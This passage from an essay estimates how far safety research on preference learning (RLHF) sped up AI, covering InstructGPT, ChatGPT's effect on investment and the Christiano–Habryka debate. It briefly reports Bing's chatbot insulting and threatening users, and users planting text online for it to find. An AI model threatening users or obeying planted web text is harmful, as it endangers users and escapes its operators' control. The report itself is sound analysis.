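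The Cold War lasted much longer. Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that American mathematicians had largely neglected. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in the United States who might have known the answer before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet American mathematicians' total output and citations changed little once Soviet results became available. Perhaps the most important results had already reached the United States, or Americans had found them independently.

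These cases show that capable people can miss a useful idea for decades, but they are a poor comparison for AI companies, which hire from each other and are trying to build similar products. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Janus chose not to publicise, is a closer one. Anyone with access to a large language model could easily have tried it, yet the wider field took more than a year to pick it up. Someone else may have noticed it much sooner than that, since Janus was not the only one who kept quiet about it.

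### The case that it would have come anyway

The general argument for a short delay is that companies had a commercial incentive to find the same technique. A company that sells a language model wants it to follow instructions, so it has a reason to look for any method that achieves this. Christiano thinks RLHF would have come anyway for this reason. Potter's history fits the argument, since mine fires and rusting steel were expensive problems that each attracted many inventors who drew on the same materials and knowledge.

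Safety researchers are also few. In a debate about whether they should publish less, one participant estimated that more than ten times as many people were working directly on capabilities. If the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities full time would speed up progress by less than 10%, or at most about three and a half months over three years. The acceleration from safety research should be much smaller, because safety researchers help capabilities only incidentally. If a tenth of their effort advances capabilities, the speedup is under 1%, or less than 11 days over three years. Christiano's guess of a few days likewise comes from a few tenths of a percent of progress over about three years.

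The headcount argument is reasonable for safety research as a whole but weaker for preference learning. When a few ideas account for most of the progress, as Gundlach and colleagues found for pretraining, a small group can produce one of them by luck. People argue about preference learning because it turned out to matter, so the average contribution of a safety researcher is a poor guide to this case.

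A group with unusual goals can also be harder to replace, because it may be the only one trying a particular approach, whereas researchers who share the same goals tend to duplicate each other's work. Clancy thinks progress is most fragile where an idea's importance is clear only in hindsight, because few people are looking for it. Preference learning may have been such an idea. Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. Potter's list includes some inventions that people recognised as important only later, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of duplication is still high, but Potter regards this as weak evidence.

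A commercial incentive leads others to find a technique sooner only if companies know where the bottleneck is. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that safety researchers working on RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had earlier doubted RLHF would have such a large effect, partly because if it did, more people focused on capabilities would already have been working on it. This reasoning is common, but it fails whenever a whole industry overlooks something.

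An idea can go unused even after many people have had it. Francisco Salvá proposed a battery-powered electric telegraph in 1804, and inventors in Germany and England had built versions by 1816. Samuel Morse started work on his in 1832, apparently without knowing about any of them. Several AI researchers say that ideas are plentiful in their field but good evidence about which ones work is scarce. If they are right, replacing OpenAI's work on preference learning would have required someone willing to pay for a convincing demonstration, and fewer people were willing to do that than had the idea.

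Based on the general evidence, I would expect others to have found a technique with obvious commercial value months or a few years later. I can't narrow the estimate much further from that evidence alone.

### The safety benefit shrinks too

If others would have developed a technique anyway, its inventors deserve less blame for accelerating capabilities and less credit for making AI safer. One critic of Christiano's work on RLHF argued that it made no difference if RLHF was coming regardless, and did harm by advancing capabilities if it wasn't.

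The dilemma leaves out the value of time. Christiano replied that it matters to do things sooner and in a different way, and that most work in science and engineering has only this kind of effect. If the replacement delay is D months, each month of earlier access benefits safety by s, and each month of earlier capabilities does harm c, then the net effect is D × (s − c). A shorter delay makes the net effect smaller but cannot change its sign. Someone who thinks the technique did more harm than good per month should still think so after learning that a rival was only six months behind.

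The two delays may not be equal, however. A company might have replaced preference learning with a cruder method that made chatbots just as popular but gave safety researchers little to build on. The capabilities would then have arrived almost as early, but the safety benefit would have come much later. Christiano argues similarly that part of the value of doing RLHF early was to steer people towards a cleaner, more flexible method and to start sooner on the harder problems that come after it. The safety benefit could also have been delayed less than the capabilities, if safety researchers could have learned the same lessons from small experiments that no company would have turned into a product.

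Anyone who uses different delays for the benefit and the harm therefore has to explain why. Habryka complained that people had defended work on RLHF partly by saying it probably wouldn't have happened otherwise. They can't also excuse its effect on capabilities by saying somebody else was about to do it, unless they can name a substitute that would have provided the capabilities without the safety benefit.

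## Learning from human preferences, from 2017 to today's models

The obvious candidate for a substitute for preference learning is supervised fine-tuning, which Google was using on its chatbots before ChatGPT came out. How good a substitute it was depends on what preference learning adds beyond it.

### How the method works

Preference learning only requires people to recognise a good answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning requires them to write one for the model to imitate. Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg and a model produces two answers, one giving clear steps and the other listing similar questions. A labeller, someone paid to judge outputs, picks the first.

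From many such choices, the developer trains the reward model to give a score, r, to any answer. The difference between two scores gives the chance that a labeller prefers A to B:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the predicted chance of the labeller's choice. Suppose the labeller prefers A, but the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 2. The predicted chance of the labeller's choice is then 27%, and the loss is 1.31. If training swaps the scores, the chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. Predictions close to 100% would often be overconfident, because people disagree about which answer is better.

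The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, to make high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answer that labellers compared, so it can give high scores to strange text that no labeller would like. To keep the language model from drifting towards such text, the developer subtracts a penalty:

reward = r − β × ln(p_new ÷ p_start).

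Here p_start is the probability of the answer under the starting model, p_new is its probability under the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the starting model writes A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, and A scores one point more than B. The average reward is highest when the odds of A grow by a factor of e^(1/β). If β is 0.5, that factor is 7.4, so the model ends up writing A 45% of the time. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the model almost always writes A.

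### From video games to InstructGPT

Researchers had trained AI on people's choices well before safety researchers took an interest. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, cited ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, the oldest from 2011. They wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues on much simpler problems. The 2017 paper's contribution was to make the approach work with deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots.

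Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. Between half an hour and five hours of these comparisons was enough to train a system on most of the tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. These results made training on human judgements look practical, which many researchers had doubted.

Christiano wanted the method for safety reasons. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate a model's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train the model to do what they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems with very capable systems, whose actions might have consequences that people could not judge. Methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, might fix this. But they also relied on expensive human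 judgements, so Christiano wanted to get the basic version working first.

Applying preference learning to language models took Christiano longer than he planned. He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. That summer he and a colleague, Alec Radford, tried it on LSTM language models, but the results did not look good enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, and later judged that this timeline had been about 2.5 times too optimistic. Irving, who had joined in mid-2017, started a larger team in 2018. The team had to build much of the software for fine-tuning large language models before it could finish its first project in 2019.

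In that project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). They first trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. With only 5,000 comparisons, they produced a model whose text people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred its summaries to those written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some labellers were looking for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy.

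Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their labellers more carefully than the previous team had and kept in close contact with them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they asked people to compare the models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters themselves. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preferences to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The team said long-term concerns about misaligned AI were part of their motivation, so the work fits the definition of a safety-motivated technique. Christiano thought the method now looked ready for use in products.

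Ryan Lowe, who had worked on the summarization research, led the effort to apply learning from human preferences to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the result, InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and then ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Training the largest model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

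These four papers came out 27, 12 and 18 months apart. The methods Christiano had hoped to study next took longer still. He had expected debate and similar approaches to start giving interesting results on medium-sized versions of GPT-3, and later said his estimate of the model size needed was off by a factor of about 100.

### How large was the gain?

OpenAI's labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI had trained all sizes of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so the larger model had used about 135 times as much compute. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a researcher's note written soon after the InstructGPT paper came out, argued that such a ratio should interest even people who cared only about capabilities. If effective compute grows by a factor of 11.6 each year, a 135-fold gain equals 2 years of growth.

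That figure is too high because its baseline is a raw pretrained model. Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with better alternatives of the same size:

| Alternative to InstructGPT, all with 175 billion parameters | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt that included examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' answers | 73% |
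| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on T0 | 79% |

FLAN and T0 are collections of standard language tasks, such as classification and translation, rewritten as instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 137-billion-parameter model trained on Google's FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 test sets when neither model saw worked examples. Training on FLAN worked less well for the requests that OpenAI's customers made. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of these requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

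The comparison with FLAN therefore partly reflects the choice of training examples. Labellers also preferred a model trained on the contractors' answers, without preference learning, over the FLAN version about 70% of the time. Attributing InstructGPT's whole advantage over FLAN to preference learning would credit the method with the effect of this difference in data.

The reward model's formula gives an estimate of how much each training step contributed to the improvement over GPT-3. An 85% win rate corresponds to a difference of 1.73 points and a 73% win rate to about 1.0, so preference learning contributed nearly 60% of the improvement and supervised fine-tuning the rest. This split is only approximate, since the same calculation ranks GPT-3 with a good prompt slightly above the supervised model, while the paper ranks it below.

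Even the 73% probably overstates how much preference learning helped. The supervised model had learned from only about 13,000 prompts, and the money spent on rankings could have bought more. Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough to match it. He thought several rounds, with people editing the model's own outputs, could have come "pretty close", but would have taken real work. Christiano thinks supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

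Ratios like 135 are also large because making a model bigger does little to make it follow instructions. Google's LaMDA, a chatbot with 137 billion parameters, shows the same effect without any reinforcement learning. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) found in *LaMDA* that 92.3% of the chatbot's replies made sense in context after fine-tuning. They estimated that an untuned model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to do as well. By that measure, Google's method was also worth a factor of 100 or more in model size, or at least 1.9 years. If both methods look this good next to an untuned model, we can learn very little from the ratio about how much better one is than the other.

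The summarisation results give a more useful upper estimate, because the baseline was a supervised model. A preference-trained model beat a supervised model ten times its size. But the supervised model had learned to imitate summaries by ordinary Reddit users, which labellers liked less than the preference-trained models' summaries, and a company could have paid for better examples. The preference-trained models also wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues found that length explained about a third of their advantage over supervised learning at 6.7 billion parameters.

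Preference learning may not have improved performance on some tasks. It initially made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and mixing in some ordinary pretraining reduced these declines but did not eliminate all of them. By contrast, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported better performance on almost all the language tests it used. So the gain is clearest for open-ended requests, where people judge the answer.

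### Who else was close?

Before ChatGPT, Anthropic and DeepMind had also built assistants with preference learning. Bai and colleagues described Anthropic's in April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepMind's assistant, Sparrow, that September. Sparrow could search Google, and DeepMind trained it on people's preferences between replies and their judgements about whether it had broken any of 23 rules. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

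Neither Anthropic's preference-learning work nor DeepMind's Sparrow is good evidence of independent discovery. Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, co-wrote the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, and Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT before moving there. Irving is the last author on the Sparrow paper, and DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper. Habryka argued that Anthropic should not count as an independent case because of this overlap in researchers, and that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own preference-learning system by the time ChatGPT was released.

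The idea of applying the method to language was more widespread. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) trained chatbots on signs that people were enjoying a conversation and penalized them for drifting from the starting model. It came out two months before OpenAI's first paper applying the method to language models, by Ziegler and colleagues, who credit the earlier work for the penalty. They also cite concurrent work by Böhm and colleagues, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), which learned a reward for summaries from only 2,500 human ratings and then trained models with reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the best existing systems.

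Given these papers, somebody would probably have combined preference learning with language models in 2019 or soon after, even without OpenAI. The papers are weaker evidence that the 2017 paper's work would have happened anyway, because both groups could have read it. Neither group trained the kind of general assistant that made preference learning commercially valuable, one that could handle whatever a customer typed.

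Google came closest to that with a different method. For LaMDA, crowdworkers rated replies as sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and the model learned to predict their ratings. To answer a user, it generated several candidate replies, discarded those it predicted were unsafe and returned the one with the best predicted quality. Google also used the predicted ratings to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000, and fine-tuned the model on those.

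LaMDA therefore already had a learned quality score and a way to train on high-scoring text. Replacing one round of filtering with repeated rounds on the model's own outputs would have brought it much closer to OpenAI's method. Glaese and colleagues note that Meta's chatbots SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3 did not use reinforcement learning either. Google may have lacked the aim of building a practical assistant more than the technique. Schulman remembers LaMDA as a chatbot for fun, good at playing a persona but not at practical tasks such as improving someone's code. Changing that would have required new ratings and examples, which a company of Google's size could have collected within months once it decided to.

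OpenAI itself might also have developed a substitute for the work. Schulman was the lead author of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, and says that he and his team turned to language models after GPT-3. Christiano thinks they would have done preference learning or something equally good. Habryka objects that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if somebody had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling language models. This objection applies to a scenario in which every safety-minded researcher holds back. If only the work from 2017 to 2020 were removed, Schulman would still have had the right skills and a strong model.

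OpenAI took 30 months to get from its first paper on preference learning for language models to the InstructGPT paper. A team that started from nothing when GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020 and took just as long would have finished around the end of 2022, nine months after InstructGPT. It could have gone faster, since it would have had a far better model from the beginning. But it would have had to learn for itself how to get reliable judgements from labellers, and its managers would have had less reason to believe the method worked.

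### What became of it

In 2023 researchers at Stanford found a way to learn from comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation, uses the formula for the drift penalty in reverse, inferring scores from changes in the model's odds. In the egg example with β at 0.5, a one-point difference in score multiplied the odds of A by 7.4. So if a model's odds of writing A have grown by a factor of 7.4 since the start of training, it is behaving as though A scored one point more than B. The developer can put these implied scores into the reward model's loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

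*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) cites direct preference optimisation, which a Stanford group developed, and another method that trains a model on ranked responses. Meta used direct preference optimisation for Llama 3 in 2024, in several rounds that each began with supervised fine-tuning. Simpler methods like these make it more plausible that researchers would have found something as good without OpenAI's version. However, the Stanford group derived its method from the formula that OpenAI had used.

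Developers have also replaced some of the human comparisons with AI feedback, beginning with *Constitutional AI* (2022). Its method started from models that Anthropic had trained on human preferences.

A bigger change was reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run code against tests, so nobody has to judge which of two answers is better. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes an experimental version that was trained this way directly after pretraining. It was rewarded only for correct answers and the right format, and it learned to work through problems at length.

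For the finished R1, DeepSeek still used reward models based on human preferences to make the model helpful and harmless in general conversation. Alibaba's May 2025 report on Qwen3 describes a similar approach. Alibaba first trained the model to reason on problems with checkable answers, and later used a reward model trained on human preferences for requests with no reference answer. Developers still use preference learning where quality is a matter of judgement, but much of the progress in mathematics and programming has come from other methods.

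The estimate of total acceleration depends heavily on whether reasoning training descends from preference learning, because reasoning models have improved so quickly. Researchers cited by Ziegler and colleagues had already been applying the core idea of reasoning training, reinforcement learning with automatic scores, to language tasks such as translation since 2015. Rewarding correct answers requires neither labellers nor a reward model, the parts that safety researchers contributed. DeepSeek also showed with an experimental model that a pretrained model can learn to reason without any preference learning first.

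The two kinds of training have more in common in their engineering, since both involve generating large numbers of answers from a language model, scoring them and updating the model without ruining it. DeepSeek's algorithm was a variant of PPO with a penalty for drift. Schulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI's flagship reinforcement learning effort in 2022 trained models to follow instructions. Preference learning had given the company a commercial reason to build the software and employ the people, and both were available when it turned to reasoning. Without them, OpenAI would probably have started reasoning training somewhat later, but the delay seems unlikely to have been longer than the time needed to build the tools.

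### A range for size and delay

Preference learning in 2022 probably had a 2- to 10-fold gain on open-ended requests over supervised fine-tuning that had received as much money and care. The upper end comes from the summarisation results, where the baseline was weak, and the lower end is a guess at what "pretty close" means. At a growth rate of 11.6 times a year, 2-fold and 10-fold gains equal about 3 and 11 months of growth.

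A replacement delay of six to eighteen months from early 2022 seems reasonable. A shorter delay would require Google or Schulman's team to have moved faster than OpenAI's safety researchers had. For the delay to be longer, they would have had to overlook a method that academics had already tried on chatbots and summaries, while OpenAI was selling access to its models and customers wanted those models to follow instructions. The gain from preference learning is worth less time than most of this range, so the size of the gain usually limits the estimate more than the delay does. On these estimates, preference learning made assistants of a given quality available roughly 3 to 11 months early.

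This range is for the average quality of answers, while Habryka's case for a larger effect is about the worst ones. He argues that supervised examples would have given developers much less control over what a chatbot says, and that offensive or controversial replies had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Sparrow offers some support, since it broke its rules less often under attack than versions with only a prompt or supervised fine-tuning. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot to the public may care more about such failures than about the average answer.

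## The release of ChatGPT and how much of its effect to credit to preference learning

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 and expected little from it. Greg Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that about 200 people had tried it beforehand, and that OpenAI had to pay them. Two months after the launch, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people were using it each month. They could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster.

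How much ChatGPT sped up AI is a separate question from how much of its success came from preference learning. Someone can believe that the launch set off an investment boom but that a chatbot trained only on example answers would have done the same.

### How rivals reacted

According to the journalist Karen Hao, GPT-3 led Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, to urge his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders took up the idea only after ChatGPT alarmed them into declaring a "code red". They then merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI group, to build the Gemini models. Meta's leaders had shown little interest when researchers asked for similar resources, but Mark Zuckerberg changed course after ChatGPT. Hao reports that Chinese companies and investors also began to fund very large models in earnest only after ChatGPT's release.

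These accounts are good evidence that ChatGPT led companies to move money and people. It is harder to say how long they would have waited without it, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a stronger model, in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Brockman expected GPT-4 to be the model that became popular, and saw ChatGPT mainly as a way to get the infrastructure working first. If GPT-4 would have alarmed rivals just as much, ChatGPT brought their reaction forward by about three and a half months. The figure could be somewhat higher, since ChatGPT had already built an audience for GPT-4.

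That limit applies to the decision to launch ChatGPT, not to preference learning. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 with the same methods, so without preference learning, GPT-4 would also have been worse.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

In early 2023, Habryka and Christiano tried to quantify this effect in the comments under Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of this effect to preference learning, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

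Christiano called the figure unreasonable, but he was assuming a much smaller total for AI investment. When he asked how much the world would invest in AI in 2023, Habryka guessed $200–500 billion. About $100 billion of that would go to start-ups and new organisations, and companies such as Google and Microsoft would spend the rest internally. Ten billion dollars is 2–5% of that total, and Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size.

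If progress rose in proportion to spending, a year of 2–5% more investment would gain 1 to 2.6 weeks of progress. Christiano expected diminishing returns and guessed that the increase would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Including effects other than investment, he estimated that the ChatGPT release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks.

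Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks of acceleration from the same $10 billion. He multiplied its effect by 3 to 5 because he thought much of the money would go directly to building very advanced AI, while most AI investment goes elsewhere. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had enormously changed competition between companies.

| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | $10 billion | Accepts $10 billion |
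| Share of all AI investment in 2023 | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Extra weight for money aimed at advanced AI | 3 to 5 times | None |
| Time gained from the release | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| Part played by preference learning | At least half | Small, since supervised training would have had a very similar effect |

The weighting explains most of the gap in weeks between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of Christiano's range is 2 weeks and the midpoint of Habryka's is about 11, a ratio of 5.7. The midpoint of the weighting is 3.9, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the race between companies and everything else.

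Habryka based the weighting on what he called a random guess, that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up advanced AI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research aimed at it. If all the new money went to such research, a weight of 3 would require that 26% of existing investment was already going there, and a weight of 5 would require 11%. Those shares are plausible because Habryka's investment total was broad enough to include Tesla and governments. Google's merger of its laboratories also suggests that much of the new effort went into the most advanced models. Some extra weight therefore seems right, though 5 is probably too high, because some of the new money surely went to applications.

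### Can so many causes each be worth $10 billion?

Christiano also objected that if ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion, the same credit should go to the existence of OpenAI, the invention of the Transformer, Microsoft's willingness to invest, Google's decision not to scale up its language models earlier, and many other things. Added together, these effects would far exceed the total variation in AI investment.

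Habryka replied with a rough estimate. He guessed that AI investment varies by about 50% depending on the year, and that half of this variation depends on which products succeed. That attributes $50–125 billion to product success, of which $10 billion is 8–20%. He thought this was a reasonable share for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano then corrected his own objection in Habryka's favour. Variances, which are the squares of typical deviations, have to add up, but the sizes of the effects do not. Suppose that 100 independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion. The variances add up to 100 × 10² = 10,000, so the typical swing in the total is √10,000, or $100 billion. The sizes of the effects sum to $1,000 billion, ten times the swing, without any contradiction. By this measure, if ChatGPT's effect was Habryka's $50–125 billion, it would explain between 0.6%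 and 4% of the variance, leaving plenty for other causes to explain.

The correction makes the $10 billion figure easier to believe, but the correction assumes the causes are independent. Many on Christiano's list are not. For example, OpenAI's language models depended on the Transformer.

### The guesses against actual spending

A commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in AI, and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, each could pay about 55,000 people $300,000 a year. Those companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people for all purposes. The commenter guessed the four would spend about $50 billion combined.

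The companies' accounts support the criticism. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $150 billion on capital investment in 2023, including Amazon's warehouses, roughly the same as in 2022. Habryka's upper figure of $400 billion for established companies is therefore hard to defend. But a lower total makes ChatGPT's share larger. If start-ups received $100 billion and the big companies spent $50 billion, an extra $10 billion would be about 7% of the total, and Christiano's conversion would give two to three weeks before any weighting.

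The larger increase came afterwards, when the same four companies' capital investment rose to about $230 billion in 2024, and it has kept rising steeply. Christiano had suggested asking how many dollars of spending ChatGPT moved forward and by how long. If ChatGPT brought an $80 billion rise in annual spending forward by three and a half months, about $23 billion was spent earlier than it would have been. Much of that rise had other causes, including GPT-4, so $10 billion looks like a reasonable guess for the amount ChatGPT moved forward.

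### Why did people use it?

ChatGPT was fine-tuned from GPT-3.5, a newer base model that finished training in early 2022 and was much better at programming than GPT-3. OpenAI had also changed the data, the interface and the price. Habryka was therefore wrong that preference learning was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Comparing two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models comes close to isolating the effect of preference learning. OpenAI released text-davinci-002 to developers in early 2022 and text-davinci-003 in late November, a few days before ChatGPT. It trained 002 with supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that labellers had rated highest. For 003, it used a reward model and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's list of models, copied in *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023), describes the two as having "similar capabilities".

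*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 002 and 003 on 21 sets of language-understanding problems. The two did about equally well on most tasks, but 003 was worse at judging whether a review was positive and whether two sentences meant the same thing. On one test about opinions in laptop reviews, 002 scored 86.4% and 003 scored 83.8% without worked examples. With three examples, 002 scored 85.4% and 003 scored 85.9%.

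These tests have short correct answers, so they cover little of what people like about a chatbot. OpenAI also warned that it might use different data for different models, and 003 may have had other improvements. Even so, 002 is a good stand-in for what a company without preference learning would have sold, because it already used human ratings to choose training examples. Users' impressions varied. One who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year noticed a big improvement from GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another had tested 002 in conversation and found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. A third thought the main advance was that ChatGPT kept track of longer conversations, which may be unrelated to preference learning.

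The people who built ChatGPT emphasise its conversational training and format. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), OpenAI's Liam Fedus says the team used much the same method as for InstructGPT but added conversational data, which helped a lot. Schulman adds that the models differed little in ability on standard tests, but ChatGPT was easier to use. He later told the Dwarkesh Podcast that labellers had struggled with the earlier task of completing a text helpfully, because it was poorly defined. They had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk, he said, so the chat model developed a more consistent personality. He thought OpenAI's previous preference-trained model would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT if given a chat interface, though it was worse at getting facts right and knowing its limits.

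OpenAI had offered instruction-following models for months before ChatGPT without causing a stir, but this is weaker evidence than some people think that the interface must have mattered most. The main such model for most of 2022 was 002, which had neither a free chat website nor reinforcement learning, whereas ChatGPT had both. The preference-trained 003 was available for only a few days before ChatGPT, too short a time to show whether it would have become popular among developers.

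On this evidence, free access and the chat format probably explain most of ChatGPT's popularity, with the stronger base model making it worth using. Brockman's paid testers had the same chatbot before the launch and showed little enthusiasm, which suggests that quality alone did not create the demand. Preference learning could still have been decisive if OpenAI would have considered a chatbot too risky to release without it, but accuracy tests are poor evidence of whether that was the case.

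### Bing's bad month

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4, known internally as Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot insulted and threatened some users. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed from its behaviour that Microsoft had not used preference learning. Habryka treated the Bing release as the experiment that the argument had lacked. Microsoft had apparently used the next best method and got a product that he called economically unviable, while ChatGPT had withstood months of attempts to provoke it.

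One reply was that Microsoft had simply done a poor job, since Bing's chatbot repeated itself in ways that 002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither of those used reinforcement learning. Habryka agreed that bad training data was a plausible explanation but doubted it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the problem with more supervised training alone, the chatbot would still fail far worse than ChatGPT. Bing's chatbot could also search the web, and some users planted text online for it to find, an attack that ChatGPT did not face at the time.

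Bing is weak evidence about how well supervised fine-tuning can work, because we can only guess at its training method and there are so many other differences. It is better evidence about what companies will release. Microsoft responded to the bad publicity by limiting the length of conversations, but kept the chatbot online. This shows that a company could launch a badly behaved chatbot, at least when it was already racing to catch up with ChatGPT. OpenAI faced no such pressure from a popular rival in November 2022 and might have waited longer before releasing such a chatbot.

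### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic could have launched a chatbot before OpenAI did. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and other available models had narrowed. Billy Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* (2024) that the company had finished training a chatbot far more powerful than any Amodei had seen when it decided, in summer 2022, not to release it. ChatGPT came out about three months later.

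According to NDTV, Amodei said in 2026 that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race, and that "probably the world gained a few months" because the company delayed its launch. He thinks Anthropic also lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting. Anthropic could have launched three to eight months before ChatGPT, depending on which version was ready for the public, so the delay could have gained about a few months at most.

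The gain would have been smaller if OpenAI heard about Claude anyway. A LessWrong commenter gave a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. By Schulman's account, his team had been building a chat assistant for most of 2022 as a successor to WebGPT, which makes this less likely. His account does not explain why OpenAI released a chatbot in November.

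The episode helps separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the launch. Anthropic had already described an assistant trained with preference learning in April 2022, but the big technology companies did not start racing until ChatGPT was released. We cannot tell from this case what a chatbot without preference learning would have achieved, because Anthropic used the technique too.

### Splitting the credit

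Habryka estimated that preference learning accounts for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which amounts to four to eight weeks of acceleration or more. Christiano gave no percentage, but if the share were a tenth, his estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT's total effect would leave preference learning with one to three days. In that case, the disagreement about the share would matter nearly as much as the disagreement about the total effect.

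A reasonable estimate is that ChatGPT's release brought much more advanced AI forward by three to ten weeks, because money aimed at advanced AI deserves some extra weight and GPT-4 was only months away. Crediting preference learning with 10–30% of that effect fits the small differences between 002 and 003 while allowing for its value in preventing embarrassing replies. Multiplying the two ranges attributes two days to three weeks of acceleration to preference learning. This estimate covers only the effect of ChatGPT's success on much more advanced AI, and it assumes that time gained through early investment is not lost later. It is compatible with assistants of a given quality having arrived 3 to 11 months early.

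Christiano's best-known figure, a few days, is smaller partly because it covers only his own work from 2017 to 2020. He gave it in a footnote added long after the original post, where he also guessed that speeding up progress by a few tenths of a percent placed him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten. That guess is at least arithmetically possible, since a hundred people with an effect of 0.3% each would account for only 30% of progress.

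He did not think even a somewhat larger effect would be alarming. He argued that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week would do little harm, because so few people were working to reduce the risks in 2018 that an extra week would have achieved little. He also thought critics were focusing on the wrong thing, and that the stronger case against safety researchers was that they had helped to train large language models in the first place.

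## Scaling laws and the training of GPT-3

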